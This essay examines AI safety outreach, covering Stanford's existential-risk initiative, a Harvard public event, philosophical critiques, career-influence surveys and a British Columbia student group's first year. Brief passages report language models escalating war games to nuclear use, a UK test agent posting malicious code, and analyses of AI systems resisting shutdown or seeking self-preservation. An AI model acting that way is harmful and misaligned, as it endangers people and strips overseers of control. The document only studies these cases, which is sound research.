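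Publications connected with the initiative cover a wide range of threats. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* includes a study of climate distress among teenagers in Bangladesh and several papers on AI. In one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries in a war game. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth, who went on to teach Stanford's AI safety course, also wrote with the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider about why armed forces can't trust AI.

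The initiative was still running in 2026. Its April symposium filled all its advance in-person places. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026) listed only one speaker under computer science, Stuart Russell, who gave the opening talk. Others spoke about nuclear weapons, biodefence and energy. The initiative's summer fellowship had 164 active applications, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*. There are no published figures on how many past fellows kept working on existential risk, or how many of those chose AI.

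### The host and questioner

Academics can help without doing any AI research. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the physics lecturer Greg Kestin spent more than half the time questioning Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that Kestin had gathered counterarguments and common questions from colleagues inside and outside academia, and from people in AI safety.

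Kestin asked, for example, whether large language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI. These models learn from human writing, so they may be better at interpreting what people value. This was a good challenge to Soares's claim that training produces goals nobody intended. Advocates usually reply that a system can understand people's values without sharing them. Kestin and Soares suggest that such questions may explain why two of the experts lowered their estimates, but two people are too few to tell.

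An ally like Kestin can bring an audience that an advocate would struggle to reach alone. Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the event, and the organisers publicised it to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list. People may also be more willing to listen to a physics lecturer they know, whose job doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, than to Soares, who runs an organisation devoted to the problem.

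Kestin wasn't a complete outsider, though. His work at Harvard focuses on AI and its implications, and he wrote up the audience survey with Soares. A moderator who wants sceptics to trust the results should leave the survey to someone else.

Such an ally usually lacks authority on technical claims. If a speaker says that a particular training method can't work, a physicist or lawyer can ask for the evidence but may not be able to judge the answer. The simplest remedy is to invite a machine learning researcher who disagrees with the speaker. A moderator can also send the hardest technical questions to experts beforehand and ask what a convincing answer would sound like.

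### Do outsiders question the argument or just endorse it?

Critics could object that outsiders will repeat claims they can't check. The title "professor" makes a historian who warns that AI will probably escape human control sound authoritative, even if the historian learned about it in six online sessions. The same problem affects outsiders who dismiss the danger. Edwards told the Washington Post in 2023 that AI taking over enough computers to end humanity was "not happening" because there would be too many humans in the loop for 20 or 30 years. The malicious code that the UK AI Security Institute's test agent posted in 2026 was nowhere near a takeover, but it makes his confidence harder to justify.

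Academics from outside computing can more reliably judge the parts of the argument that don't depend on how AI systems work. A philosopher can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and a political scientist can say whether countries have kept agreements similar to those proposed for AI.

Another objection is that advocates want outsiders' endorsement and would rather not hear their doubts. The organisers choose the fellows, and much of the money comes from a funder that already considers the risk serious. PIBBSS's organisers were pleased by the 2023 fellows' "lasting commitment to work on AI risk". By that standard, a fellow who studied the argument carefully, decided it was wrong and went back to neuroscience would look like a failure.

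The philosophy fellowship provides the best evidence against this objection, because several of its fellows criticised the case for AI existential risk or the field itself. J. Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal would give an AI system reason to stay switched on and gain resources. Gallow used decision theory to show that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would be somewhat biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires and keeping its options open. Gallow found no similar bias towards the other goals on Nick Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports expecting catastrophe.

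Advocates can answer that companies don't choose an AI system's goals at random. They train systems to finish long and difficult tasks, and money, computing power and time would help with most of those. This reply may well be right, but it replaces the claim that almost any goal is dangerous with a claim about how companies train AI. To answer Gallow's criticism, advocates therefore have to state their argument more precisely.

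*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which the former fellow Jacqueline Harding co-wrote, criticises the field's priorities. It argues that AI safety should include all work to prevent harm from AI, and that people should judge each project on its merits rather than treating bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Many of the academics who complain about AI existential risk would agree.

The special issue also published criticism from philosophers outside the fellowship. David Thorstad argued against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, partly because good ideas get harder to find, which corresponds to a high β in the growth model above. Sven Neth's paper instead makes the problem look harder. Stuart Russell and colleagues had proposed that an AI system would let people switch it off if it was uncertain what they wanted. Neth showed that the system might still refuse, either because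 it didn't value learning more about people's preferences or because it wasn't certain to learn the right ones.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, co-edited this issue with Kirk-Giannini, so the Center was at least willing to help critics publish. But most readers of *Philosophical Studies* are philosophers, and there is little public evidence that AI companies changed anything because of these papers.

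Allies can also disagree with each other. By 2023, Luby seemed to find the arguments about AI persuasive. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but had come to believe there should be room to think about AI safety. They had still built the course and the initiative together. An organisation that wants to show it welcomes such disagreement could ask its fellows to estimate the risk before and after the programme, and publish how many lowered their estimates.

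## How many careers has outreach changed?

Outreach has probably changed the careers of at least a few dozen people, but nobody has measured this properly. In the most cited survey, from 2023, a quarter of respondents who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed a university group among their four main influences. At the University of British Columbia, about seven of the student group's roughly 50 participants now work in AI safety, but it is unclear how many would have done so anyway.

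### The 2023 survey

People who promote student groups often rely on this survey. Chin and Rodskog (2026), who lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, cite it in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, where they call such groups "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, cites it in *AI safety fieldbuilding* as evidence that field-building works, since over 60% of respondents credited a specific project with helping them choose their path. Respondents named 80,000 Hours more often than anything except university groups, so it has an interest in the result.

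Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to find out what its own grants had achieved. Bergal (2026), who works on those grants, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. They wrote down the four influences they thought had mattered most to their current career path, without a list to choose from, and Coefficient Giving sorted the answers by hand.

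| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The question was open-ended, which is a strength because respondents had to think of their university group themselves. But the ranking depends on how answers were grouped. All university groups worldwide counted as one influence, while each writer was counted separately. Yudkowsky and five other writers in the results received 101 mentions in total, probably from fewer than 101 people, since some respondents probably named two writers. Even so, books and blogs may have influenced about as many careers as university groups did.

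Many of the 82 respondents must have meant an effective altruism group, rather than an AI safety group, by "university group". The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when many people came to AI safety through effective altruism and effective altruism groups far outnumbered AI safety groups. Bergal thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly, and warns against treating the results as up to date.

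Bergal also warns that Coefficient Giving found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. A programme that recruits from student clubs, for example, will supply the names of people who joined them. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have reminded them of projects it had funded. Eli Rose's earlier survey, in 2020, had a similar bias by design because it focused on people likely to have been influenced fairly recently. This made it better suited to learning which projects were having an effect than to estimating what share of people in the field owe their careers to them.

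### The students who never entered the field

Even a perfect sample of people in the field would leave out students who attended a group and then went into other work. The 82 people who listed a university group would represent one in 12 of the students reached if groups had reached 1,000 by 2023, or about one in 244 if they had reached 20,000, and the survey results would be the same in either case.

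Bergal concludes from the survey and many conversations that some fairly simple projects "reliably influence people's career trajectories". The survey is good evidence that groups sometimes do this, but judging whether they do it reliably would require data on the students missing from it. A low success rate might not bother a funder, since a few dinners and printed readings are cheap compared with a researcher's career. It should matter more to an organiser deciding whether to spend 15 hours a week on a group.

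People can also name something as an influence without meaning that they would have done something else without it. Bergal asked several people in AI safety what had mattered most to them, and says she hand-picked the examples. Adam Kaufman, who joined the Harvard group's reading course and made most of his close friends there, thinks without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". He also got to know the head of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, at one of its retreats, and now works there. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Each would count in a survey as one respondent influenced by a university group, though Kaufman's group made a much larger difference to him.

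Some effects take years to appear. Marius Hobbhahn was in his first week at university in 2015 when someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. Hobbhahn started doing AI safety research in 2022 and now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A survey at the end of his first term would have missed this, and the seven-year gap makes it hard to say how much the book influenced his career.

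### A first year in British Columbia

A student group can count everyone who comes, including those who lose interest. Lucy and Josh founded the University of British Columbia's group in 2024, in their final undergraduate year, and published its results, good or bad.

Before term, the group's organizers wrote down that they hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety in the first year. Within two years, they wanted at least four people to be working on AI safety because of the group, and 15 more to take the idea more seriously.

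Interest in the group was much greater than its organisers expected. More than 50 people came to the launch event, and 58 applied for 32 places on the introductory course that autumn. Another 26 applied in the spring. Over the year, about 50 people took part in the group's programmes, and more than 150 joined its online chat.

Only one participant from the autumn course wanted to lead a discussion group in the spring. The founders offered an optional project during a week without classes, and nobody did one. They then held a one-day project event in the week before final exams, and two people came.

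About seven former participants now work in AI safety. If all of them took part in the programmes, that is roughly 14% of the 50 programme participants, which would be a remarkably high rate for a club in its first year. Josh guesses that the group helped cause at least some of these career changes. One of the group's successes shows why he is cautious. At a dance class, Lucy mentioned AI to a man who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later got into MATS and a fellowship at Anthropic. The group may have helped him, but he was already well on his way to a career in AI safety when Lucy met him.

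### Did the course change anyone's plans?

Josh had started the group partly because he believed students give so little thought to their careers that a strong argument about AI risk would redirect many of them. The founders tested this in the autumn by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI."

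After the first session, 22 people answered and the mean was 3.41. After the seventh and last, 16 people answered and the mean was 3.69. The median was 3.5 both times.

Dropouts alone could have produced this rise. The first 22 answers add up to about 75 points (22 × 3.41) and the last 16 to about 59 (16 × 3.69). If six people whose answers totalled 16 points left, and everyone else gave the same answer twice, the mean would go from 3.41 to 3.69 without anyone changing their mind. Here is an invented set of answers that fits all the published figures:

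| Answer | After first session | Dropped out | After last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongly agree) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 16 |

In this hypothetical version, the three people least interested in an AI safety career left, as did three fairly keen ones, perhaps because they had too much coursework. The real answers may have been quite different. If mostly keen people left, the course had a larger effect on those who stayed than the averages suggest. Nobody can check who left, because the answers were anonymous and the founders could not match each person's first and last answers. A group could solve this by asking each person to make up a codeword and write it on both forms.

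The founders also collected the initial answers after the first meeting instead of before it, so the results leave out any change during that meeting. Josh forgot to repeat the survey in the spring. His impression from leading discussions was that people weren't changing their career plans, which fits the figures.

### Why so few changed course

This puzzled Josh at first. He thought AI had a double-digit percent chance of causing extinction within a decade, and expected people who heard the argument to treat it as urgent.

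Some of the founders' explanations are about jobs. AI safety has few paid posts, and competition for them is fierce. The university had no faculty with a clear interest in the subject, and no significant AI safety organisation was based in Vancouver or elsewhere in western Canada. Unlike Harvard's group, the group had no former members with impressive jobs to point to. Some students had to earn money or meet their families' expectations, so they couldn't spend months training without pay for a post they might not get.

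These obstacles would have stopped some students even if the course had fully convinced them. A similar course near sympathetic professors or employers might lead to more placements without being any more persuasive. This makes it hard to compare British Columbia with Georgia Tech, where more than 15 members found fellowships or jobs in 2025-26.

Seven weekly meetings may also be too little time to change someone's career plans. The founders think it often takes months or years to absorb the argument about AI risk, and that few people take any idea seriously enough to rearrange their lives around it.

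The group's publicity also attracted people with other concerns, because the founders had defined AI safety broadly to include bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. People focused on extinction were consistently outnumbered, and most members wanted to spend more time on harms AI is already causing. The founders describe a "tug-of-war" over what to discuss. They think the broad definition helped attract so many people on a socially liberal campus. The definition may therefore have increased the number of applicants while reducing the share who wanted to work on catastrophic risk.

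The survey statement covered only global catastrophic risks, so it would not count a student who joined because of deepfakes and now works on them, even though that outcome isn't a failure. The founders advise new groups that care mainly about catastrophic risks to start small, establish that focus and expand later.

Organising the group did more for the founders' own careers. During the second term, Lucy did a full-time AI safety fellowship in London, and both founders have since gone on to work in the field. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* also says that organisers have often had the most impactful careers to come out of such groups. But people who start an AI safety group are usually already interested in the subject. Lucy and Josh had attended a workshop in California before they founded theirs, so the group doesn't fully explain what they did next.

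### From placements to a counterfactual effect

A placement is a member's move into a paid fellowship or job in AI safety. To find the counterfactual effect, meaning the difference outreach made compared with what would have happened without it, an organiser has to subtract two kinds of placement:

counterfactual effect = placements − people who would have entered anyway − people who displaced an equally good applicant

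Take the seven people from British Columbia, and assume that three of them would have found similar work at about the same time without the group. That leaves four, which would just meet the founders' two-year goal. Now assume that two of those four got posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, and that those applicants left the field. The effect is

7 − 3 − 2 = 2 people.

That is 4% of the 50 participants, compared with 14% before the subtractions. Both assumptions are guesses. If only one person would have entered anyway and one other displaced somebody, the effect would be five people. If five would have entered anyway and the other two displaced somebody, it would be zero.

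The formula counts each person as either a whole career or nothing, which is too crude in some cases. Someone who entered the field six months sooner because of the group has added only half a year of work. A displaced applicant who finds another AI safety job isn't a loss to the field, and a recruit who is much better than the applicant they displaced adds a good deal.

Outreach programs can estimate how many careers they changed by following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. This is better than asking participants what they would have done otherwise, as Arkose did when it asked whether a call had accelerated their involvement, because participants can only guess. The British Columbia group turned away 26 people in its first term and could look up what they are doing now. If 14% of participants and 7% of similar rejected applicants work in AI safety, about half of the participants'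 placements would probably have happened anyway.

One club is far too small for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14% and 7%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 300 people.

Dozens of student groups would have to pool their records, with applicants' permission. Kairos is in a good position to arrange this because it is already building a database of participants and job applicants, which it hopes could also help track the impact of field-building programmes.

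So far, Kairos has only counted placements. It searched its past records for people who now work full-time at core AI safety organisations, checked each one by hand, and found about 80. Kairos believes a large fraction of these careers are mainly due to its work, partly because many of the people had not been through another organisation's programme. This is useful evidence, but people can also find the field through a friend, a book or the news.

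### Who would have got the job otherwise?

Student groups never meet the applicants displaced by the people they recruit, so those applicants are easy to forget. According to *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, the next-best candidate would otherwise usually have done the job, and would probably have had similar skills and values.

People disagree about how often this happens in AI safety. Kairos's research training programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. When a student group helps a member get one of those places, somebody else almost certainly misses out. Kairos says many of the extra applications are weaker, but the number of good ones has risen too.

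*Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* describes a different market, in which important institutions "ruthlessly compete" for the few people who can do hard safety work. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation that rejects hundreds of beginners may still be unable to find someone to lead a research team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what employers and others have published about hiring, also found that senior people are scarce, but warned that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable. Student groups mostly supply beginners, so displacement is probably a bigger problem for them than for a programme that recruits experienced managers.

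How much a successful applicant adds also depends on how unequal the applicants are. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* considers two possibilities. In one, applicants' potential impact follows an exponential distribution, in which most people would have a fairly ordinary impact and larger impacts are increasingly rare. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and the average applicant would do one unit of good in it. The best would be expected to do about 5.2 units and the runner-up about 4.2, so hiring the best person instead of the runner-up adds one unit. The gap would still be one unit with 1,000 applicants.

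The other possibility is that a very few people are many times better than everyone else. The expected gap between the best applicant and the runner-up then grows as more people apply, so it is worth reaching a very large number of students to find one more exceptional person. Many AI safety organisers believe something like this. However, exceptional students already interested in the subject may be the most likely to find AI safety work without help. No public data show which possibility is closer to the truth.

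The same model includes the cost of failed attempts. Its example is a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives a tenth of her income to charity and takes six months off to look for an AI safety job. If she doesn't find one, she loses six months' pay and charities lose the tenth she would have donated. A student usually gives up less, perhaps a summer internship, but a group that counts its placements should also count the members who spent a year applying without finding a position.

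Some placements could do harm by the advocates' own standards, if members make AI more capable instead of safer. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS wrote that its alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those working to make AI more capable by eight to one. Another commenter argued that people's worries about existential risk had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, field-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Someone replied that the movement should then also get credit for the many people now working on catastrophic risks, without whom the world would understand those risks less well. Whether field-building has done more harm than good depends on how much those companies sped AI up, which is much harder to estimate than the number of people a club has placed.

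### Is it too late to recruit undergraduates?

If powerful AI arrives soon, some students may finish training too late to help. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues that once AI can do nearly every remote job, it will also do the alignment research, making human researchers largely obsolete.

Suppose an undergraduate needs three years to become useful and a doctoral student in machine learning needs one. Their remaining working years would be:

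| Powerful AI arrives in | Undergraduate | Doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0 | 2 |
| 6 years | 3 | 5 |
| 12 years | 9 | 11 |

The doctoral student has two more working years than the undergraduate in every row. If AI arrives in three years, those two years are the only ones either student gets, but they make little difference if it arrives in twelve. If the three dates are equally likely, the undergraduate can expect four working years and the doctoral student six. An organiser who could recruit two undergraduates with the same effort as one doctoral student would then do better to recruit the undergraduates, assuming all the students were equally good at the work. There are usually more undergraduates on campus, and they tend to have more time for clubs.

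Someone who is nearly sure that AI will arrive within three years should still prefer the doctoral student. But even people known for expecting AI soon are often unsure. In early 2025, the same post quoted a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that gave a 38% chance of AI that can do nearly every remote job arriving in 2025 or 2026. It hasn't arrived. Dropping those two years and scaling up the remaining probabilities, as the post did when 2024 ended, gives about a 39% chance of arrival between 2027 and 2029 and about the same chance of arrival after 2035. Kokotajlo may well have changed his mind since, but on those odds an undergraduate who needs three years runs a serious risk of being too late and is about as likely to have most of a decade to work.

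The simplest reply to the argument is that three years is too long an estimate. Bergal says some university students have started doing useful work less than a year after getting involved, and thinks the objection applies mainly to high-school students. Kairos estimates five to nine months for its most promising participants. In the table, an undergraduate who needed only six months would have 2.5, 5.5 or 11.5 working years, more than the doctoral student in every case.

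But these are only the fastest students. In British Columbia's programming course, most people got only halfway through the first chapter in seven weeks. Kairos also thinks students are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency, and some are leaving university early to do so. An organiser can't assume that a whole cohort will or should do the same.

Beginners may also need to learn more as AI improves. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. Another replied that clever beginners will use those systems to learn faster, and that most of the good done in AI safety comes from helping others understand what is happening and what they could do about it, rather than from research. The first commenter thought that beginners who can't help with research will struggle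 to find mentors, but agreed that the problem is much smaller in policy.

Policy may also suit late starters because there is still so little AI regulation to study that they can catch up quickly, according to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*. The paper suggests steering technically skilled students towards policy if they couldn't contribute to research within three years. They could begin by answering a government's public request for comments on AI, which takes weeks and lets them find out whether they like the work.

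The argument about lateness is weakest for people who will never work in AI safety. A student who understands why an AI system might resist correction can vote, question a candidate or write for a newspaper straight away, and so has the full 3, 6 or 12 years to act. One informed voter has very little influence compared with one good researcher, but a lecture can reach hundreds of people, and governments are unlikely to restrict AI companies without public support. A group that cares about building this support should judge itself by what students understand when they leave, since it can learn almost nothing about this from its placements.

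In 2025, student groups funded by Open Philanthropy were not allowed to lobby or take part in politics. Explaining the risk to students is different from campaigning for a bill, but members who become worried may want to do both. A successful campus campaign could also make conservatives more suspicious of AI safety, because most universities lean left. That would be a problem because any law that restricts AI companies for long will probably need support from both liberals and conservatives.
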